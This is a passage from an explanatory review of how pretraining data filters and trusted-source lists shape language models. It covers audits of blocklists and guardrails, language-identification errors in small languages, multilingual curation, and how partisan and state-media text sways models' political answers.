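Comparing finished corpora avoids having to simulate a filter, but it depends on the same dialect model. The model labelled 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 as African American English, compared with 0.0009%, or about 16,000 out of 1.8 billion, in FineWeb-Edu, which has a strict educational filter. Labelling errors could not easily explain a 200-fold difference, but some of it could come from song lyrics and lists of artists, which an educational filter would remove in any dialect.

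### Mentions of women and transgender people

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested filters for harmful content on sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin, taken from about 103,000 English pages in Common Crawl. They ran four pretraining filters: the C4 blocklist, the Hatebase list of slurs, and two toxicity classifiers. They also ran three guardrails, models that check what users send to a finished assistant and what it writes back.

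| System | Cisgender mentions flagged (%) | Transgender mentions flagged (%) | Mentions of men flagged (%) | Mentions of women flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT toxicity classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
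| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The paper concludes that both filters and guardrails flag transgender people and women too often. Its figures support this for the guardrails but for only one of the four pretraining filters. The C4 blocklist, which consists largely of sexual vocabulary, flagged transgender mentions far more often than cisgender ones, while Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged them slightly less often. A developer who used the Dolma classifier instead of the blocklist would avoid most of the disparity in this test.

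The flag rates are also much too high to be typical of the ordinary web. According to the paper, they come from 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. If so, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences in that sample that mention transgender people, not 76.8% of everything written about them. But the figures for cisgender mentions don't fit that description. The four filters' rates add up to only 77%, and they would add up to at least 100% if each sentence had been flagged by at least one filter. The comparison between groups may still hold, but the rates don't show how much text a developer would lose.

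The most extreme results were for sentences that mention people from Central America. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% and Hatebase 0.2%.

The paper gives no sample size for Central America, only a minimum of 50 sentences for any region it analysed. The 0.2% figure implies more than 400 sentences, because a single flagged sentence in a sample of 400 or fewer would round to a higher percentage. Those sentences might still come from very few websites, and the confidence intervals treat each one as separate evidence even though hundreds could be near-copies from one network of pages. The United Nations counts Mexico as part of Central America, so pornographic sites that use "Mexican" as a category would produce this pattern, with nearly every sentence failing a sexual blocklist and almost none containing a slur.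 Until someone counts the source sites, the figures are weak evidence about how filters treat Central Americans in general.

To check the systems' decisions, Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, after weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. The sentences they would have kept included a description of how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, and one about the public reaction to a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s.

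The students' answers show that the filters make many mistakes, but 88.5% is not an estimate of the error rate, because the researchers chose extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be borderline cases. The students agreed on 85% of decisions, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. They also judged single sentences, while the C4 rule deletes a whole page for one word. A harmless sentence may come from a pornographic page, and a long medical article may be removed because of a single term.

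### Quality filters that favour mentions of women

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), an earlier audit by two of the same researchers, gives more realistic removal rates. They took five samples of English pages from Common Crawl and identified the people named in them by matching the names to Wikidata. They then grouped the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial. They included only people with a Wikipedia page, so most are well known.

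| Filter | Western men (% removed) | Post-colonial men (% removed) | Western women (% removed) | Post-colonial women (% removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter based on WebText-style pages | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

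Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of the blocklist. It removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men. But the Perspective classifier, a widely used Google tool, removed mentions of all four groups at almost the same rate, and both quality filters removed fewer mentions of women than of men.

The quality filters affect the finished corpus more than the blocklist does because they remove much more text. Even a large ratio between two removal rates can have almost no effect on a corpus when both rates are low. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. At the rates in the table, the blocklist would reduce their share to 21.2%, while the filter based on WebText-style pages would raise it to 24.7%.

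The audit doesn't explain why the quality filters favoured women. Perhaps the pages about men include more sports results, which contain little continuous prose. Within each gender, whether the filters favoured Western or post-colonial people depended on which reference corpus they used. Both findings make "filters remove marginalised groups" too broad a summary.

### Pictures and captions

Developers of image models also filter web data, and an audit of one of their filters found some of the same patterns. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied 12.8 million captioned pictures from CommonPool, a public dataset. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers. The more similar the lists, the better the caption supposedly describes the picture. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose lists are most similar.

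This filter removed captions with words for LGBTQ people more often than captions with other identity words, as the C4 blocklist did, although it has no list of offensive words and no reference corpus of good prose. It also removed more material from websites outside the West. It kept the largest share of material from stock photo sites, and a much larger share than average from *The New York Times*.

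Hong and colleagues call it "exclusion amplification" when a filter disproportionately removes a group that was already scarce. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with a single face, commercial face-analysis software labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more after. The filter changed the mix of languages more. English captions made up 35.5% of the dataset and 48% of them survived, which would raise their share to about 57%. CLIP had been trained on English, so its low scores for other languages partly reflect its lack of training in them.

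The pattern for race was different. When the researchers used CLIP's own representations to group faces by race, the filter kept pictures in the Black group most often, followed by the Latino, White and Asian groups. They warn that these labels are only guesses about the people shown. A group could also lose more pictures because the websites that feature it have poor captions.

The audit is useful mainly as a warning that a filter can disadvantage a group even when nothing in its design refers to people. The specific gaps it found cannot be assumed to apply to text, where filters work differently.

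### From missing text to a weaker model

In these audits, researchers measured what filters remove, but none trained a model on the filtered data to see whether it worked less well for the groups concerned. Several of the papers predict that it would. Dodge and colleagues call poor performance on text by and about minorities "a direct consequence" of removing such text.

The prediction is plausible, but filtering can improve a model even on subjects whose pages the filter removes more often, as Longpre and colleagues found with academic questions. The pages that a group loses might be mostly spam.

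*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) tested how filtering training text affects the resulting model. Welbl and colleagues trained models on text with toxic documents removed and compared them with a standard model. They measured each model's loss on the same documents about different groups, so that documents that are hard for any model to predict would not distort the comparison.

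Filtering raised the loss on every group's text, but by different amounts. The standard model predicted text about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on text about actresses. Loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, even though the standard model had a lower loss on that text (3.46) than on text about European Americans (3.68). Tweets in African American English also fared worse than tweets in White-aligned English.

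Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar effect when they tested ways of making a language model less toxic. One method, PPLM, steers a trained model away from toxic words as it generates text. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. These are increases in loss of about 0.74 and 1.46. PPLM does not change the training data, so these results are only indirect evidence about the effects of filtering a corpus.

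Both 2021 studies concern toxicity, so they don't show whether a quality filter harms the rural writers, home inspectors or African American English speakers whose text such filters removed in the audits. A model's higher loss on a dialect doesn't necessarily mean it serves speakers of that dialect worse, because it may still answer their questions correctly.

A direct test would be to train two models on the same number of tokens, one with a group's discarded pages restored, and compare how well they answer questions from members of that group. This would be expensive, because the group's pages may be such a small part of the corpus that a small model would show no difference.

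Restoring the filtered pages might not help, either. The native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The speakers also judged 29% of the dialect texts that passed the blocklist unsuitable for a model to produce, though they seldom agreed on which ones. A developer who only loosened the filter would recover more of this material along with the genuine writing.

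## Languages with few vetted sources

Most of the audits in the previous section covered only English. When a filter removes half of some group's English pages, a model can still learn English from billions of others. Few languages have that many pages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and for many of them a curator would struggle to find even one newspaper or publisher to approve.

### The uneven supply of text

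Two open corpora give a good picture of what the web holds. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sorts the non-English pages of Common Crawl into 1,868 combinations of language and script. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) gathers 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, 55% of them in English. Neither corpus is vetted, since both admit any page that passes their filters. Wikipedia is the nearest thing to a vetted source that exists in hundreds of languages.

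| Language | Wikipedia articles, December 2026 | Active Wikipedia users | Share of FineWeb2 by file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,000 | 252,000 | Not included |
| German | 3,170,000 | 33,300 | 8% |
| Catalan | 810,000 | 2,400 | 0.2% |
| Basque | 512,000 | 1,100 | 0.02% |
| Welsh | 285,000 | 180 | 0.01% |
| Hindi | 173,000 | 820 | 0.6% |
| Swahili | 140,000 | 220 | 0.02% |
| Amharic | 16,000 | 70 | 0.01% |

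The web corpus HPLT 3.0 has about 5,000 English tokens for every Basque one, but English Wikipedia has only 14 times as many articles as Basque Wikipedia. A corpus made only of encyclopedias might therefore give Basque a larger share than the open web does, though of a far smaller total. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but its Wikipedia has only a third as many articles as the Basque one. The amount of encyclopedia text in a language seems to depend more on its number of volunteer writers than on its number of speakers.

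Books and news are harder to count by language. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) used one open scraping tool to collect six billion tokens of German news, most of it published since 2022. That is nearly twice as much as all the Basque text in HPLT 3.0, which comes to 3.2 billion tokens. GPT-NL's public corpus was built for a Dutch model, yet it has almost six times as much English as Dutch.

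The Bible is the main book online for many of the smallest languages. In 70% of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and the Bible accounts for most of them. Only 203 of the 1,868 combinations have at least 10,000 documents, and some have fewer than 20.

A curator who approved only English sources would also miss material that those sources never mention. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, counted 5.4 million research publications that the 36 editions cite. English Wikipedia doesn't cite 2.3 million of them, about 43%. The count doesn't show how much of each publication an article uses, so it measures the breadth of the sources better than the knowledge in the text.

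### Errors in identifying languages

A language identifier is usually a small classifier that gives each page one language label and a confidence score. It can only assign labels for languages it was trained on. One widely used identifier covers 176 languages, and GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues chose for FineWeb2, covers about 1,880. A page in any other language is either dropped or mislabeled.

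Developers then discard pages whose confidence score is too low. The multilingual corpus mC4 required 70% confidence for every language. Penedo and colleagues trained Swahili models at different thresholds and found that about 30% worked best, although even that removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. Arabic and Russian did best above 80%. The researchers therefore set each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median score, within limits of 30% and 90%. A language with a median of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points gets a threshold of 40%, which keeps pages that mC4's rule would discard.

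A fixed threshold is likely to do the most harm to text in dialects and to mixed-language pages. A page that switches between two languages gets only one label, and its score may be low for both. Such pages may be common. In HPLT 3.0, an average of 71.5% of the segments in a language's documents appeared to be in that language, and the figure was usually lower for languages that have little text or are closely related to a larger language.

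The opposite error puts text from a bigger language into a smaller one's corpus. Suppose a crawl holds 10 million pages in Spanish and 10,000 in Asturian, a related language of northern Spain. A language identifier recognises 95% of the Asturian pages and mistakes one Spanish page in 1,000 for Asturian. The resulting "Asturian" corpus will contain 9,500 Asturian pages and 10,000 Spanish ones, so more than half of it will be Spanish. On a test with equal numbers of pages in each language, only about 0.1% of the pages the same identifier labelled Asturian would be Spanish.

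Fluent speakers checked samples of HPLT 3.0, and Oepen and colleagues estimate from their answers that 19% to 31% of its Asturian texts are in another language, often Spanish. For Bosnian, the estimate is 66% to 75%, and most of those texts are in Serbian. The Bosnian errors may do less harm because the two languages are close. FineWeb2 has 506 million words labelled Middle High German, which people stopped writing around 1500, and only 570 million labelled Swahili, so much of the supposed medieval German is probably mislabelled.

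Penedo and colleagues found that mislabelled documents sometimes made up more than 90% of the text identified as a small language. To remove them, they listed words that are common in each language and rare in others, and dropped documents containing none of those words. A check of three languages found that this raised the share of correctly labelled documents by almost 30% in some cases. But the filter was too strict for some languages, such as English-based pidgins, which share most of their words with English. They restored some of those pages by looking for the language's name or code in the web address.

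### Rules and reference corpora

Quality rules developed for English can misclassify ordinary text in other languages. A limit on average word length that suits English is wrong for German, where words are longer, and for Chinese, where they have fewer characters. Thai and several other languages are written without spaces between words, so a program has to work out where each word ends before it can apply the rule.

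Another rule requires a page to contain at least two very common words, such as "the" in English. Penedo and colleagues drew up lists of common words for other languages, partly from Wikipedia. Some editions of Wikipedia contained so much English that many words on the resulting lists were English. A filter using such a list could reject good pages in the local language and keep English ones.

Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models to compare ways of adapting the filtering rules. One method sets each threshold to remove the same fraction of text as the English threshold removes from English. None of the methods they adopted reused the English thresholds unchanged. With adapted rules, the average score for Turkish rose from 19.3 to 20.7, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Filtering can therefore help outside English if there is enough good text to set the thresholds.

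That condition is hard to meet for small languages. Penedo and colleagues calculated some filter thresholds from Wikipedia or, for languages without a Wikipedia edition, from the text used to train GlotLID. For those languages, the Bible is often the only clean text in the GlotLID collection. A filter calibrated on scripture can treat a recipe or a football report as abnormal. A classifier that used the same text as its reference corpus would have a similar bias.

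Developers may not notice the damage, because small languages also lack good tests. Oepen and colleagues trained models on Basque and Galician but left both out of their main results because the available tests were too hard or the scores did not rise steadily during training.

### Poor text on the web and in Wikipedia

There are still good reasons to filter small-language text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset* (2025), which describes an earlier HPLT corpus, cites a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues on the boilerplate, explicit material and non-linguistic content in web corpora. The audit found that some small-language corpora contained unusable text. A developer who dropped every filter to protect those languages could train on website menus, spam and pages in the wrong language.

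But text in a small language isn't always worse than text in English. The speakers who checked HPLT 3.0 also looked for leftover menus, cut-off sentences and similar faults. The estimated share of faulty texts was 7% to 16% for Yoruba, 4% to 11% for Galician and 29% to 43% for English. Some categories were subjective, however. One Czech reader marked 34% of texts as unnatural, and another marked 1%.

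Approving Wikipedia as a source doesn't solve the problem. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025), a reposted magazine article, describes how Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition and began by deleting almost everything in it, because he thought it could not survive otherwise. Volunteers on four African-language editions have estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles are uncorrected machine translations. In the Inuktitut edition, written in an Indigenous language of Canada, more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences may contain some machine-translated text.

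The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition can be misleading. The edition in Waray, a language of the Philippines, has only about 80 active users, and bots wrote most of its 1.27 million articles. Larger editions have more people to catch bad translations. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report that editors restricted paid contributors whose AI translations had added errors to articles.

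Poor articles in small-language editions of Wikipedia do further harm because developers use these editions to set thresholds and choose common words for web filters. Translation systems are also trained on them, so a mistake in one article can reappear in translations. For a small language, an allowlist needs to name individual articles or authors that a fluent speaker has checked, because being on Wikipedia is little guarantee of an article's quality.

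### Repeating a strict selection in German

German has less web text than English but more than the small languages, and strict filtering could still exhaust its large supply. Aynetdinov and colleagues tested whether a developer should train once on varied German pages or several times on a strict selection. They started with FineWeb2's 496 million German documents and used three classifiers to find text that was coherent, informative and educational. About 5% of the documents passed all three, giving 28 billion tokens.

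The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens each, counting repeats.

| Training text | Distinct tokens (billions) | Passes | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 100 | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent documents | 100 | 1 | 36.5 |
| Documents that passed all three classifiers | 28 | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Random documents, then the strict selection | 78 | 1.3 | 37.6 |
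| AA High, another team's filtered selection | 21 | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The strict selection beat random documents by 4.9 points, and by 5.1 points with models of a billion parameters. It kept its lead when the researchers doubled the smaller model's training to 200 billion tokens, or about seven passes through the selected text, which agrees with the English experiments on repetition. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example requests and answers, the billion-parameter model trained on the strict selection answered 24% of prompts correctly, compared with 18% for the one trained on random documents.

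The gain was largest on easy school science questions, where the smaller model's score rose from 41.1 to 50.6. On a test of predicting the last word of a story passage, training on the strict selection gave a slightly lower score than training on the merely coherent documents. All six tests are translated from English, so they barely test knowledge of German law, local history or everyday life in Germany.

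The AA High result matters more for other languages. Training for nearly five passes over this selection gave worse results than training once on random documents. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker language models that AA High's makers used to label and score the text. Repeating a filtered set only helps if the filter is good, and a good filter needs a model that can judge writing in the language. Such models are least reliable in languages with little text.

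Other evidence on strict filtering is mixed. Messmer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection*, matched the performance of ordinary FineWeb2 text with as little as 15% of the tokens. Oepen and colleagues trained three Spanish models on 100 billion tokens each, one on the highest-scoring text, one on the lowest-scoring text and one on a random sample. The lowest-scoring text was clearly worse, but the highest-scoring text was not clearly better than the random sample, and the researchers suggest that the highest-scoring text may have lacked variety. They scored text using simple rules about form, which may explain why their result differs from the German one.

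### Poor data and the curse of multilinguality

Models trained on many languages often do worse in each one than models trained on fewer, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. The usual explanation is that the languages compete for a limited number of parameters. Carranza, Mentzer, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *ÜberWeb*, argue that poor data causes many of these losses. They work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

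In one study, researchers trained models with three billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Improving only the English text raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9%, relative to the starting score. The gain appeared in every language except Bengali. Improving both halves, with separate methods for each language, raised those scores by 16.9%. Better text in the other language also raised English scores by 1.2% on average.

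The experiments show that better text in one language can help another, but they are a weak test of the curse because each model was trained on only two languages, and the curse concerns what happens as developers add more. *ÜberWeb* also describes larger models trained on all 13 languages, with only 7.75% of their training tokens in languages other than English. These models matched or beat rivals that used four to ten times as much computing, but the rivals differed in many other ways.

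The gains also don't measure the benefit of removing text. The "uncurated" baseline was a random sample of DCLM and FineWeb2, two corpora that other researchers had already filtered. DatologyAI's curation also used language models to rephrase pages, so part of the improvement may come from new text.

### Languages with far less text

German and the languages in *ÜberWeb* have much more text than most languages. Even Hindi, which has the fewest tokens of the 13, has 25 billion in FineWeb2, while Basque has about 1.5 billion. Aynetdinov and colleagues warn that the balance between quality and quantity may differ for languages with smaller corpora.

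The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to English text gives a rough estimate of the difference. *ÜberWeb*'s larger models used an average of six billion tokens for each language other than English. A developer with that budget for Basque could train on all 1.5 billion tokens four times, which would be worth about 5.6 billion fresh tokens. If a filter kept only 5%, as the German one did, the developer would have to train on the remaining 75 million tokens 80 times, which would be worth only about 1.2 billion fresh tokens. The filtered text would have to be several times as useful per token to make up for this. That might be possible if most of the discarded pages were spam or in the wrong language, but it is unlikely if they were ordinary Basque.

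English training text also helps less with languages that are less similar to English. In *ÜberWeb*, better English text raised scores by 8.6% for languages such as Spanish, French and German, and by 3.9% for languages such as Hindi and Arabic. The gains for Amharic or Inuktitut may also be smaller than those for Spanish.

Translation is another way to increase the supply. Carranza and colleagues added machine translations of English pages to their Hindi, Bengali and Arabic training text. Randomly chosen pages barely helped, but pages that had scored well on a quality filter raised results by 5.1%. Oepen and colleagues have translated educational English pages into 36 languages and language variants, producing about a trillion tokens. But building a good translation system for the smallest languages requires the kind of text they lack. Translated pages also cover what English speakers chose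 to write about, so they are a poor source on local life.

### Benefits of non-English text for the whole model

Developers who remove non-English pages may also make their models worse in English. Nguyen (2026), in *Data as Foundation*, found that popular filters leave out non-English material that can improve a model's overall performance. Nguyen studied models trained on pictures and captions, using translated captions and standard vision tasks. A photograph of a Japanese kitchen can teach a model about stoves whatever language the caption is in. Text alone has no picture to provide that link, so language models may not benefit as much.

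Some evidence comes from text alone. Raw crawl eventually helped Mohri and colleagues' larger models predict clean English, even though most of it had failed an English filter. The gain could have come from extra information in the other languages or simply from more varied text. *ÜberWeb* cites earlier research in which developers replaced much of the English text with good text in other languages without lowering English scores. A developer with plenty of good text in English and other languages may therefore be able to keep the other languages with little loss in English performance.

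### Collection by speakers

The Basque and Catalan Wikipedias are useful to developers because many volunteers who know the languages keep working on them. Basque has fewer than a million speakers, yet its Wikipedia has more active users than the Hindi edition and three times as many articles. Catalan Wikipedia has about 2,400 active users, who are much more likely than Waray Wikipedia's users to find and correct bad text.

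Communities can also write material for post-training. The Aya initiative produced a dataset in 65 languages for teaching models to follow instructions. These examples can make a model more useful to speakers of those languages, but they are far too few to replace the billions of tokens the model needs in pretraining. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset* lists collections that people audited or curated by hand, including ROOTS and Serengeti, and concludes that this manual work is difficult to scale.

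Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb2, an automatically built corpus, gave better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. In some languages, however, they got better models from a corpus that specialists had designed for that language alone.

Speakers could also use an allowlist to avoid some of the errors that automatic filters make. Someone who knows that a radio station publishes in Yoruba can approve its pages without a language identifier, even if they mix in English or use unusual spelling. A developer could add those pages to the filtered web text, which would restore writing the filters had removed and exclude nothing.

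## Whose viewpoints a list of trusted sources carries

A curator who approves a radio station also brings the station's opinions into the training data. If all the approved stations lean the same way, a model trained on them may lean that way too, or may know the other side only from its opponents' descriptions. The most direct test would be to train one model on approved outlets and a matching model on the open web, then compare the range of positions each can state. The available evidence is less direct and comes mostly from experiments with partisan text, measurements of the politics of large corpora, and research on government propaganda.

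### Training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained two small pretrained models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on text with a known political leaning. They built six corpora of about the same size, taking left, centre and right text from both news outlets and Reddit. They sorted the news outlets using ratings from AllSides, a website that classifies media by political leaning. They chose established media to test whether text that is not openly hateful or toxic can still bias a model. To avoid creating hateful models, they removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful.

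The researchers measured political leaning with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. Training generally moved the models toward the leaning of the text. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. Training on news changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64, compared with 1.60 for Reddit. Using more text and making more passes over it did not push the scores to the extremes.

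The news corpora resemble an allowlist because articles were sorted into them by outlet. But both models were first trained on general text. A model trained only on the approved outlets would lack that text, so its leaning could be stronger. The political compass is also a crude test, because its statements are vague and focus on Western debates.

Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. Versions previously trained on left-leaning text were more likely to flag false claims from right-leaning media and less likely to flag those from left-leaning media such as CNN. Versions previously trained on right-leaning text showed the opposite pattern. A one-sided list of sources could therefore make a model less accurate as well as more partisan.

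Combining the partisan models raised accuracy at this task to 90.9%, from 88.6% for the best single model. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with politics, because combining several models often improves accuracy, and Feng and colleagues compared the combination only with single models.

### The politics of ordinary corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled English documents from the training data of three open models and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

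| Training data | Use | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
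| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

The true ratios may be higher. In a test on news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

Dolmino 3 went through stricter quality filtering than Dolma 3. It has a slightly smaller share of political text but almost the same balance between left and right, so the filtering seems to have had little effect on that balance. The Pile, which mixes web pages with chosen collections such as books and academic papers, has the highest ratio of the four pretraining corpora, but four corpora are too few to show whether the choice of collections caused this. An allowlist of news outlets could change the balance much more than a quality filter, in either direction, depending on which outlets the curator chose.

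Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in each corpus with those its model took. They used 239 policy statements, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week, from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave the models 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version. A model that always took the same side on an issue would score 1 or −1, and one that took each side equally often would score 0.

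Across eight policy issues, the correlation between the positions in a corpus and those of the model trained on it averaged 0.88. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each correlation rests on only eight points. The positions in the four pretraining corpora also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's answers would correlate with almost any of these corpora, including those it wasn't trained on.

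The similarity between the corpora may explain why models from different developers often sound alike. Answers from OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 mostly favored the same side, although the researchers had chosen models whose training data did not overlap. Someone who consults several models for a second opinion may get the same political slant from each. If developers all adopted one list of trusted sources, their models could become even more alike.

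### What post-training adds

OLMo 3's base model, which had only been pretrained, already had the same political lean as its later versions. Post-training made its answers more consistent, partly because base models are bad at following instructions. On this evidence, a model's political lean comes from pretraining, and post-training strengthens it.

A study of attitudes to countries reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models with the chat models their developers had made from them. The researchers described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down a foreign military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and order, and asked which had acted *less* justifiably, so that a habit such as always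 choosing the first answer would cancel out.

They scored each model's attitude to China as

ln(P(China) / P(other country))

where P is the probability that the model gave to each answer. A score of 0 means no preference. The base version of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15, which was not significantly different from neutral. The chat version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

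Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Six of the seven therefore moved in the direction their developers' nationality would suggest, but with so few models, a split that uneven could be chance (p = 0.125). Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent also accept that a forced choice between two answers may fail to reveal some of the base models' preferences. They tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, and left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and other subjects on which Chinese developers' preferences are strongest.

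Other research finds effects at both stages. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to follow instructions can reverse the direction of its political bias. They showed models real people's survey answers before asking political questions, which made the results more stable. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that pretraining affects cognitive biases much more than finetuning does, but these are systematic errors of judgement, not political opinions.

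*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measures total bias at 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after training on example answers, and 51.5% by the end of post-training. About a third of the final amount was therefore present after pretraining. The bias that the paper calls deep stayed close to its pretrained level, while the shallow bias kept growing.

Choosing the pretraining sources therefore gives a curator only partial control over a model's opinions. A developer can pretrain on very varied text and still produce an assistant with a narrow range of answers. Narrow pretraining is harder to fix. Post-training can change which position a model favors, but if the pretraining text left out a group's arguments, someone has to teach the model those arguments explicitly or include them with the question.

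### Government messages on the open web

Training on the open web doesn't avoid the influence of powerful institutions. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese government messages into training data and then looked for their effects on models.

The researchers compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. One collection contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

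To find shared text, the researchers counted the five-word sequences in each document and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts. The similarity is 0 when two documents have no sequences in common and 1 when their counts are identical. They treated a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. For example, two documents with 500 different sequences each would match if they shared 100. Two research assistants checked pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

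About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the average rate, while the rate for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions ranged from 3.3% to 24%. Only 0.13% of CulturaX documents matched when compared with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether their models had memorised Chinese state-coordinated text. They took 20-word phrases typical of this text and gave the models the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, which suggests that they had been trained on the state-coordinated text.

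### Testing the effect on answers

To see what such text does to a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on up to 64,000 documents of three kinds:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other state-controlled news from the same period and on similar topics
- ordinary Chinese web pages that did not match the state-coordinated collections

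All versions then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had received only the post-training. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on web pages agreed that it is, while the version trained on scripted articles called China a democracy.

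The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese. The model was trained on the Chinese text at the end of its pretraining, when new text has more influence, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of mixing a little propaganda into a huge corpus. It shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much such news has changed the answers of any commercial model.

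The researchers looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models by asking identical questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China and chose the one originally in Chinese as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

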